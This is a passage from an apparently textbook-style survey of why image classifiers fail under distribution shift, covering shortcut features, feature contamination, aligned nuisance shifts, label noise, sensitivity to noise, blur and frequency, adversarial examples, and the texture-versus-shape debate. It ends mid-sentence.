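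The experiment shows that good representations are hard to copy, but it does not rule out shortcuts as the reason. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain the shortfall, since any shortcut in the original's representation should harm both networks equally. But a copy could learn its own shortcuts for predicting the representation. If part of CLIP's representation responds to a cow's shape, a copy trained on images of cows in pastures could produce nearly the same values by detecting grass.

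Training can make a network put weight on a feature that is unrelated to the label, which Zhang and colleagues call feature contamination. Suppose a ReLU unit has begun to respond to cows, and background brightness averages 0.5 in pictures of both cows and camels. Each cow picture that activates the unit pushes the unit's weights towards everything in that picture, including the brightness. Camel pictures push the other way, but only if they activate the unit. If 95 percent of cow pictures and 5 percent of camel pictures do so, the net push towards brightness is proportional to $0.95\times0.5-0.05\times0.5=0.45$, so the unit gains weight on brightness. In a linear unit, all the pictures count and the pushes cancel.

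Contamination does no harm while the background feature keeps its usual values. If brightness drops, the unit's input drops too, and if the input becomes negative, the unit outputs zero and no longer carries information about the cow. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in their setting has almost no error on the training distribution but substantial error after such a shift. A linear network in the same setting puts almost no weight on the background features. The shift in the proof is severe, because it turns every background feature from positive to negative at once.

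Evidence from deep networks is weaker. After training, their units tend to respond strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to the rest, as the theory requires. When Zhang and colleagues surrounded CIFAR-10 pictures with red pixels unrelated to the label, a ResNet trained on them learned features that were visibly different in colour. Neither observation measures how much accuracy networks lose to contamination.

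Zhang and colleagues conjecture, on preliminary evidence, that training on a sufficiently diverse dataset makes a network represent the unrelated features more linearly rather than removing them, so that they interfere less with the core features. If contamination is common, it would help explain why networks respond to nuisance features such as overall brightness.

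## How a harmless change becomes an error

A weight on a shortcut or nuisance feature does no harm while that feature keeps its usual value. Errors occur when such features move far enough, in the wrong direction, to outweigh the rest of the score. For a linear classifier this is plain arithmetic. Let the score be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots$, where a positive total means "cow" and a negative one "camel". If a change to the picture moves each feature $x_i$ by $\delta_i$, the score changes by

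$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i .$$

The change shifts the model's score by the sum of each feature's movement times its weight. If the core features don't move, only shortcut and nuisance features contribute to this sum. The answer flips when the shift lowers the score for the current answer by more than the margin. A feature can therefore contribute to an error only if it moves and the model gives it weight.

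### One shortcut that reverses

In the model of animals and backgrounds, Li trained a linear classifier on the two clues with cross-entropy and a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. Li proved that if the animal always indicates the right label, the background still gets a positive weight, but a smaller one than the animal. Reversing the background then lowers the margin but never changes the answer. If the animal is sometimes misleading, the background gets the larger weight when its correlation with the label in training exceeds the animal's reliability $\gamma$.

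The table shows the weights for a training correlation of 0.80 and $\lambda=0.01$. Each clue is 1 or −1, so reversing the background changes the score by twice the background's weight. The margins are for pictures in which the animal indicates the correct label.

| How often the animal is right | Weight on animal | Weight on background | Margin, usual background | Margin, opposite background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
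| Always | 2.98 | 0.85 | 3.83 | 2.13 |
| 77.5% of the time (γ = 0.55) | 1.02 | 1.90 | 2.91 | −0.88 |

In the second row, the classifier follows the background whenever the two clues disagree, so it is wrong exactly as often as the background is. Its error rate therefore rises from 15 to 65 percent as the correlation in the new data, $\rho_{\text{test}}$, falls from 0.70 to −0.30, as in the earlier table of accuracies. A classifier that relies on the animal has a constant error rate of 22.5 percent.

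Li concludes that finding a shortcut in a trained model is not enough to predict failure. The training data determine whether the classifier adopts the shortcut, but it does worse than the animal rule only if $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is below $\gamma$, which can't be determined from the training data. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. For a learner that picks whichever clue makes fewer training errors, Li proved that the chance of picking the shortcut is at least $1-e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\Delta$ is the training correlation minus $\gamma$. With $\Delta=0.25$ and 600 examples, this chance is at least 99 percent.

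Experiments on larger systems show the same pattern, although real clues are neither binary nor independent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) added more and more wrong labels to the training data of text classifiers, which weakened the core signal but left the shortcut as it was. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way relied more on the shortcut, and their accuracy collapsed on test data with the correlation inverted. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested systems that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples per class. Their accuracy fell when the background sounds changed, and fell further when the test sounds of one class had the backgrounds of another class's examples. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, on clinical data with an extremely strong artificial shortcut, ordinary models did worse than chance once the correlation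 flipped.

### Many small weights

A classifier can also fail when no single feature has much effect. Suppose that a picture has a score of 1, that the classifier changes its answer when the score falls below 0, and that 400 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.01. If a harmless change lowers every one of these features by 0.5, each reduces the score by only 0.005, or half a percent of the margin. Together they reduce it by 2, to -1, and the classifier gets the picture wrong.

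If each feature is as likely to move up as down, independently of the others, the 400 small changes mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum is $0.005\times\sqrt{400}=0.1$. Flipping the answer would take a sum ten times as large, which practically never happens. But if every feature moves in the direction that lowers the score, the changes add up to $0.005\times400=2$, and the score falls from 1 to −1.

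In both cases, every feature of the picture has moved by 0.5, so the total distance is the same, $\sqrt{400\times0.5^2}=10$. The aligned movement has 20 times the effect because 20 is the square root of the number of features. With 40,000 features, the factor would be 200. Alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since the answer flips once more than 300 of the 400 features move the wrong way. When the features move independently, about 200 move the wrong way, give or take 10.

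The effect of a harmless change depends on how a classifier spreads its weight across nuisance features, as well as on how much weight it gives them. A single nuisance feature with a weight of 0.2 gives a weight vector of the same length as 400 features with weights of 0.01. Independent noise affects both classifiers equally, because its effect depends on that length. But the effect of an aligned change, in which every feature moves in the direction that raises the score, depends on the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 0.2 for the first classifier and 4 for the second, so moving each feature by 0.5 raises the first score by 0.1 and the second by 2. A test with independent noise alone would not reveal this difference.

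Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which many weak features reverse together in the test. They added a second channel to pictures of handwritten digits and set each of its pixels to 0 or 0.1, a difference too faint for a person to notice. A neural network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, each added pixel independently agreed with the label 55 percent of the time in one part of the data and 60 percent in the other. In the test, every added pixel disagreed with the label, and the network's accuracy fell to zero, even though the digits were as legible as before.

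One can see why by treating the 784 pixels of a digit picture as votes. If each pixel is right 55 percent of the time, the right answer wins by about 78 votes on average, and the majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. In the test, every pixel votes for the wrong answer, so the right answer loses by 784 votes, ten times its average lead.

The reversal in this experiment is deliberate, but the layers of a network can also turn ordinary, undirected grain in a photograph into movements that line up. This can happen even though grain averages zero at each pixel, so one would expect it to act like the independent movements, which rarely matter.

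### When an error is nearly certain

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved a theorem about when movements of this kind cause errors. They assume that a linear rule using only the signal (core) features could label every example correctly, and that the shift moves only the nuisance features. Let $k$ be the number of nuisance features on which the trained classifier puts some weight, and let $\nu_i$ be the average movement of feature $i$. The theorem has three conditions:

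1. Each of the $k$ nuisance weights has an absolute size between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. The average movement goes against the classifier, so that $-\sum_i w_i\nu_i\ge a\sum_i|w_i|$ for some positive $a$.
3. No example's positive score is larger than $\tau a k$.

The movements must also be independent of each other, with a spread around their averages of at most $\sigma$ (the standard deviation, if they follow a bell curve). Then the shift pushes any positive score to zero or below with probability at least

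$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau a-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

where $C$ is the largest positive score. A shift in the opposite direction does the same to negative scores.

In the 400-feature example, $\tau=M=0.01$, $k=400$ and $C=1$. If each feature moves against the classifier by 0.5 on average, then $a=0.5$ and $\tau ak=2$, so all three conditions hold. With $\sigma=0.5$, the exponent is −50, so an error is practically certain. The table shows the results for smaller average movements, and its last column gives the exact probability if the movements follow a bell curve.

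| Average movement against the classifier | Average score afterwards | Error probability guaranteed by the theorem | Actual error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | none | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 86.5% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The error rate rises from about 2 to about 98 percent as the average movement goes from 0.2 to 0.3, although each feature still varies by 0.5 around its average. Because there are so many features, these variations cancel out, and the small shift the features share determines the prediction. This may be why making a corruption slightly stronger can sometimes ruin a prediction that had seemed safe.

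Most datasets contain some examples with large margins, so the third condition seems unrealistic. Sanyal and colleagues also proved a version of the result in which only some examples need small margins, and the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to their share. In simulations, the share of positive examples with a margin below $\tau ak$ came very close to the actual error rate after the shift.

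The second condition is harder to accept. Sanyal and colleagues argue that it is mild, since a shift exactly perpendicular to the weights is very unlikely and even a slight misalignment is enough. But a slight misalignment isn't enough in the 400-feature example. Suppose each feature's average movement is 0.5 up or down, with the direction fixed at random. Then $a$ is typically about 0.025, a tenth of the 0.25 needed. With the same weights and margin, a random direction would typically be enough only with about 40,000 nuisance features. A real network may have that many, but its margins would probably be larger too. So a harmless change will usually cause errors only if there is some specific reason for it to line up with the model's weights.

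In the simulations, the researchers deliberately moved each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its trained weight. They also tried shifts in other directions. When the training data contained wrong labels, models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data if the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction. As the angle approached 90 degrees, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. Without wrong labels, this was true at every angle.

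### Wrong labels and better models that do worse

If someone has labelled a cow as a camel, a classifier can fit that label only by memorising incidental details of the picture, as it does with exceptions to a shortcut. Memorising them adds weight to nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models that have one signal feature and fit every label exactly with the shortest possible weight vector.

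Their simulation had one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, with a fifth of the training labels flipped. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose on familiar data but fell on shifted data. Without the flipped labels, accuracy rose on both. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to fit (600 in 3,000, compared with 60 in 300), and the nuisance weights grew in number and size as the set grew.

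This is a warning about large, carelessly labelled datasets, but it depends on how the shift was built. The shift was aimed at each classifier's own weights and changed the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute nuisance weights, so a classifier with more nuisance weight was bound to lose more. A change that is the same for every classifier, such as a fixed amount of blur, might miss much of the added weight. The simulation shows that more data can leave a model more vulnerable to a targeted shift, but not that ordinary changes will cause more errors.

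In two experiments with neural networks, researchers chose shifts in the data without tailoring them to the trained weights. In the first, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in coloured pictures, where colour was correlated with the label more strongly in training than in the test. They flipped some of the training labels and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Networks that did better on data like the training data also did better on the shifted data when few labels were flipped, but did worse on it when many were.

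The second experiment used satellite images and about 400 networks of five types. The researchers kept five categories of object and chose the training images so that 90 percent followed a fixed pairing of category with region of the world, which made the region a shortcut. They gave the training images wrong labels with a probability of one half. The test images came from later years and did not follow the pairing. The relationship between accuracy on familiar and new images depended on all three ingredients:

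- With the shortcut, the wrong labels and a perfect fit to the training labels, better networks did worse on new images.
- Without the wrong labels, better networks did better on new images.
- With the wrong labels but an imperfect fit, for example because training stopped early, better networks still did better, though the relationship was weaker.
- With the wrong labels but no shortcut, there was almost no relationship.

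These comparisons are more informative than the simulation because each changes one factor and the falling trend disappears. The third is the least controlled, since the networks that fit imperfectly also included narrower and more strongly regularised ones. Nobody measured how much weight the networks put on nuisance features or how far those features moved, so the link to the theorem is indirect.

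Wrong labels are common, but they rarely make up half of a dataset. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that the standard coloured-digit benchmark has 25 percent wrong labels by design and that Waterbirds contains some by accident. Miller and colleagues found a rising line on many natural shifts, which suggests that ordinary rates of mislabelling usually don't reverse the relationship. A reversal is more likely when a model is trained to fit web-scraped data perfectly and that data contains strong shortcuts.

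### A brighter line and a green tint

Two experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues suggest how a change unrelated to the label can align with a model's weights, something neither the theorem nor Li's model explains.

In the first experiment, a faint line ran down the middle of the blue channel of every CIFAR-10 picture. The line was the same for every class, so it carried no information about the label. At test time the line was brighter and looked like a camera glitch. A ResNet lost at least 27 percentage points of accuracy, although a person could still recognise the objects.

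This happens because the blue channel also contains a copy of the object. A model that uses this copy gives weight to the whole channel, including the line. An example with two numbers shows how. Suppose the first number is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the second is the same signal plus the line, which adds 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The second number always has the right sign in training, so it seems entirely reliable. The maximum-margin classifier gives the first number a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.4.

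If the line becomes brighter by 4, every score rises by $0.4\times4=1.6$. Camels had scores of −1.0 or −1.4, so the classifier now labels all of them as cows. It still labels the cows correctly, with more confidence. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, even though the change is identical in every picture. A change can therefore push a whole class towards the wrong label without having any relation to the label.

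Nagarajan and colleagues tested the explanation by erasing the object from the blue channel and leaving only the line. A network trained on those pictures lost no accuracy when the line became brighter. This is good evidence because the line changed just as before, and only the reason to give it weight had been removed. They also noted that replacing the brighter line with a Gaussian shift did not cause the failure, which they attributed to the shift not being aligned with the weights. In the original experiment, the copy of the object in the blue channel was very faint, so even a weak signal can gain enough weight to cause errors.

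The second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers tinted nearly all of the 18,000 training pictures blue and about 20 green. They then tinted every test picture green. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points, even though the tint had no link to the animal in the training pictures. The loss was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green.

The tint divides one black-and-white picture between two channels. A blue picture has 95 percent of the original brightness in the blue channel and 5 percent in the green, and a green picture has the opposite. Adding the two channels gives the original picture whatever the tint. Subtracting green from blue gives a bright copy of a blue picture but a negative of a green one, with light and dark reversed. In almost all the training pictures, the subtracted version distinguishes cats from dogs just as well as the sum,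 so Nagarajan and colleagues call it a hidden shortcut.

Suppose a pattern of brightness has strength 1 for a cat. The shortest weight vector that gives blue-tinted cats a margin of 1 has a weight of about 1.05 on the pattern in the blue channel and 0.055 on the same pattern in the green channel. Changing the tint from blue to green lowers the blue value by 0.9 and raises the green value by 0.9, so the score changes by $-1.05\times0.9+0.055\times0.9\approx-0.9$ and the cat's margin falls from 1 to about 0.1.

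That is a large loss, but the score still has the right sign. An error occurs only if something else helps reverse the sign, such as a constant term in the score or weights that the model learned to fit the few green pictures. A deep network has plenty of both. The linear account therefore explains why a change of tint leaves a network with little margin, but not why accuracy falls by 20 points rather than 5 or 40.

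### Where the sum stops applying

A network of ReLU units is exactly linear as long as a change to the picture leaves the same units active. The formula at the start of this section is therefore exact for small enough changes, using the weights that the network effectively applies to the original picture. A larger change switches some units on or off, which alters those weights. A prediction based on the original weights can then be wrong, even about whether the score will rise or fall.

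The linear picture also treats each feature's contribution as separate, so if a nuisance feature moves, the core feature still contributes the same amount, and adding a constant may repair the score. This no longer holds when core and nuisance features share a unit, as in the feature contamination that Zhang and colleagues describe. For example, a unit might output the core value plus the brightness if the total is positive, and zero otherwise, where the core value is 1 for cows and −1 for camels.

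| Brightness | Output for a cow | Output for a camel | Difference | Difference in a linear unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the unit's output is the same for both animals, even though the core feature has not changed. Adding a constant afterwards cannot separate them. Multiplying the weight on brightness by the change in brightness would have let us predict a lower score for both animals, but not the loss of the difference between them. Other units may still carry the information, so the whole network does not necessarily fail when one unit does.

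Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in deep networks using heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributes to the prediction. They used style transfer to redraw pictures of the same objects in different visual styles. As the style changed, the object contributed less to the prediction of a network trained to copy CLIP's representations. They saw a similar pattern in naturally shifted pictures. In a linear model, an unchanged object's contribution could not have fallen. However, the evidence is mainly example pictures, and style transfer can also alter details of the object.

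Some failures have no explanation yet. Nagarajan and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 control set with a coloured line as the possible shortcut and neither geometric nor statistical skew. A linear model trained on easy data without these skews would give the line no weight, but a ResNet trained on the control set still lost some accuracy when the line changed. The researchers suspect the cause lies in how neural networks train and learn representations, which the linear theory does not cover.

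## How noise, blur and compression cause errors

People can still recognise an object in a picture after noise, blur or compression, but all three change the picture's fine detail. Noise adds false detail, blur removes real detail, and compression does some of both. How many errors they cause depends on how much a network relies on fine detail and how its layers process meaningless detail.

### Why noise does not average out

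Gaussian noise changes each pixel by zero on average, so in the linear model discussed earlier it spreads out the scores without changing their average. The units of a deep network are not linear, so the same noise can change their average output.

A calculation can illustrate this, though it does not describe any measured network. Suppose that a ReLU unit detects fine texture, and that a smooth patch of sky gives it an input of exactly zero. Noise makes this input vary around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Since the unit passes on only the positive inputs, its average output is

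$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma .$$

One unit's output still varies widely, with a standard deviation of about $0.58\sigma$. But an image network applies the same detector at many positions, and later layers pool the outputs by adding or averaging them. Over a 56 by 56 grid, the average has a standard deviation of only about $0.01\sigma$ if the outputs are independent. Nearly every noisy picture of a smooth surface then gives a pooled value between $0.38\sigma$ and $0.42\sigma$, where the clean picture gave zero. The noise therefore shifts the pooled value in the same direction and by nearly the same amount in almost every picture, and an aligned shift like this can outweigh a margin.

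Real texture can produce the same pooled value as noise. For example, a detector might subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour in an image whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The difference between two noisy pixels then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the pooled output is about 0.056. Stripes one pixel wide whose light and dark bands differ by about 0.11 give the same output. A later layer that receives only the pooled value gets the same input from a grainy sky as from a faintly striped surface.

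Noise raises a unit's average output most when its clean input is close to the threshold. The increase is $0.4\sigma$ for a clean input of zero, $0.08\sigma$ for an input $\sigma$ above or below zero, and less than $0.01\sigma$ for one at $2\sigma$. Noise therefore hardly changes the response to strong texture and mainly removes the evidence that a surface is smooth.

Whether this push causes an error depends on how much weight later layers give to the pooled value. If it does cause errors, the wrong answers should favour particular classes. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found such a pattern in the 152-layer ResNet-152, which labelled almost every picture with strong noise as a bottle. The low similarity between the class averages of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, reported earlier, also fits a systematic shift, but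 neither result proves that rectification is the cause.

### Coarse patterns and fine patterns

Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns with different widths, directions and contrasts. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it completes over a given distance. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, while high frequencies carry fur, grain and the sharpness of edges.

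Blur weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern with $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2s^2f^2}$. With $s=1$, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 95 percent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 29 percent. With $s=2$, the figures are 82 percent and less than 1 percent. A network that recognises a cow by the texture of its coat may therefore lose most of its evidence, while a person who looks at the outline loses little.

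JPEG compression, the usual method for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds off the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds fine patterns most coarsely. The rounding erases some detail and creates false edges where neighbouring blocks no longer match.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured which frequencies each common corruption changes. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural pictures have most of their strength at low ones, so noise overwhelms fine, high-frequency patterns first. Many kinds of blur also mainly change high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones.

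The same researchers trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures and found that they could learn a lot from either end of the frequency range. Accuracy was above 30 percent with only the lowest frequencies left, even though the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50 percent with only high frequencies left, when the pictures looked almost blank to a person. Fine detail therefore predicts the label well on clean pictures, so ordinary training encourages networks to rely on it.

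### Why resisting one corruption can cost accuracy on another

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it. One filter passed only fairly low frequencies, up to about 22 cycles across the picture, and another removed only the very lowest. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet pictures, averaged over five strengths of each corruption.

| Test pictures | No filter | Low frequencies only | Lowest frequencies removed |
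|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

With glass blur, the network that never received fine detail was 18 percentage points more accurate than the unfiltered one, although it had less information about every picture. Many of the blurred pictures that the unfiltered network got wrong must therefore still have contained enough evidence to classify them. The unfiltered network's extra errors came from relying on fine detail that the blur had scrambled, as one would expect if errors depend on how heavily a network relies on the features that a corruption changes.

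The results in the table also explain the trade-off. A network without fine detail has to rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog alters. Removing the lowest frequencies has the opposite effect. Training on noisy pictures, or on pictures with worst-case changes, also shifts a network towards low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that both methods helped against noise but reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast. But the trade-off is not inevitable. On CIFAR-10, training with a varied mixture of image transformations raised accuracy on 14 of 15 corruptions.

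Frequency does not explain everything. Compression hurt the low-frequency network more than the unfiltered one on ImageNet, but less on CIFAR-10. The researchers also trained a network on pictures with added random noise that had the same strength at each frequency as fog. This should have prepared the network for fog if frequency alone mattered, but its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46 percent, compared with 74 percent after ordinary training. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of the content of natural pictures is in the low ones. Another likely reason is that fog reduces a picture's contrast, which added noise does not.

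Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A rule such as "networks rely on high frequencies" is therefore too general.

### What errors in noise imply about much smaller changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network fail. Such changes can be invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that their existence follows from the ordinary errors that networks make on noisy inputs, and so doesn't need the unusual explanation it once seemed to.

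Their argument starts with a flat decision boundary at distance $d$ from a clean picture, where a picture is a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. Gaussian noise moves the point in every direction, but only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. That movement is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. It exceeds $d$ with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to the error rate $\mu$ gives

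$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.1$ and the network gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$, the boundary is about 0.23 away. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has a length of $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx39$. The nearest error is almost 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture alters each value by 0.0006, which is less than a sixth of one step in an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels.

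A network can therefore classify 99 percent of visibly grainy copies correctly and still fail after an invisible change in a particular direction. Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. If the network misclassified only one noisy copy in a million, the boundary would still be just 0.48 away.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda photograph at $\sigma=0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that error, and a search found one at 0.189. But the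 researchers also found an "indri" error only 0.024 away, so the estimate can be far off for an individual picture.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related guarantee for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a share $\mu<\tfrac12$ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. The guarantee does not limit how far the clean picture is from an error.

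In the flat-boundary account, noise does not shift the network's output in a consistent direction, which seems to conflict with the calculation for ReLU units. The two probably apply at different strengths of noise. Weak noise switches few units on or off, so the network stays nearly linear, while strong noise switches many and shifts their average outputs. A single flat boundary can never produce an error rate above 50 percent, but the ResNet-152 that answered "bottle" to nearly everything was wrong far more often than that.

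### Early comparisons with people

A 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues shaped much of this research. People and three networks trained on ImageNet sorted pictures into 16 categories under twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. People and networks did about equally well after simple colour changes. People did slightly better than the networks when contrast was low, and much better when pictures were noisy or blurred.

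The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on each distortion separately. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it had trained on, so this type of network can cope with noise. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored near the chance level of 6 percent on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture reached only 11 to 14 percent on a kind of noise left out of training, whereas a network trained on that noise alone exceeded 70 percent.

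This failure is less general than it first appeared. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, its accuracy on impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 38 to 66 percent. The two studies differed in noise strength, contrast and training data, so it is unclear why training on one type of noise helped with another in only one of them.

The same network did much worse when the noisy pictures were also JPEG-compressed. Noise training had raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3 to 67.5 percent, but with compression added, its accuracy was only 40.3 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for the ordinary network. At the strongest noise level, compression cut its accuracy from 57 to 10 percent, although a person can barely see the difference. The network had apparently learned to handle the exact statistics of noise that varies independently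 from pixel to pixel, and compression alters those statistics.

Those pictures came from ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019 and which became the standard test of this kind. It applies 15 corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression, each at five strengths. They found that newer architectures were more accurate on clean pictures but had not gained significantly in relative robustness to corruption.

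The usual score is the mean corruption error. If $E_{k,s}(f)$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $k$ at strength $s$, and $f_0$ is a baseline model, then for $K$ corruptions

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)} ,$$

usually expressed as a percentage. Because each corruption's error is divided by the baseline's, corruptions that the baseline handles well can dominate the result. On the CIFAR-10 version, Yin and colleagues found that training on worst-case changes raised average accuracy from 77 to 81 percent but gave a score of 108, worse than the baseline's 100. Under changes in brightness, for instance, the error rate rose from 5 to 13 percent, which counts as 2.6 times the baseline. Whether this training improved robustness depends on which average one uses.

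### Texture or local shape?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a well-known explanation for this fragility in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They argued that convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small detectors across a whole picture, recognise objects mainly by surface texture. Noise and bad weather distort texture more easily than they distort an object's outline.

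One experiment set texture against shape by using style transfer to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time.

The same study trained networks on copies of ImageNet redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these copies chose the shape 81 percent of the time. Training on both copies and originals lowered the corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. This looked like strong evidence that relying on shape makes a network robust.

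In other results, a stronger preference for shape did not always make networks more robust. A network trained only on the redrawn pictures handled blur worse than an ordinary one. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that pretraining on drawings of edges also increased the preference for shape but did not consistently improve robustness. The redrawn pictures may have helped because they exposed the network to many surface changes, and the preference for shape may have been a by-product.

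In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the original claim. They point out that the conflicting pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" often contains recognisable contours. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

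Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape, such as the contours of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

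| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. But their tests suppressed texture less than shape. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy more. The ResNet-50 with basic training also lost about 20 percent of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, compared with 2 percent for people. It can therefore depend on texture far more than people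 do, even if it depends still more on local shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise the original score because a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. They built a new test from 6,000 pictures with either a clearly recognisable shape or a clearly recognisable texture, and measured how high the right category ranked among all of a network's answers. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. The new test measures how well a network can use shape or texture on its own, which may differ from what it uses when a photograph offers both.

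The dispute over whether networks rely on texture or on the contours of small parts matters less for noise and blur than it might seem. Both features depend on fine detail, which blur weakens and grain obscures, so a network that relies on either will be fragile. The glass-blur result holds whichever feature the unfiltered network was using.

### Recent models

Networks trained on larger collections lose much less accuracy under everyday image changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose image models under nine kinds of change in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. Four of the models belong to OpenAI's CLIP family and two to Meta's DINOv2 family, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. The table shows the average loss in classification accuracy, in percentage points, for the best model from each family on ImageNet and on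 Food101, a collection of dish photographs.

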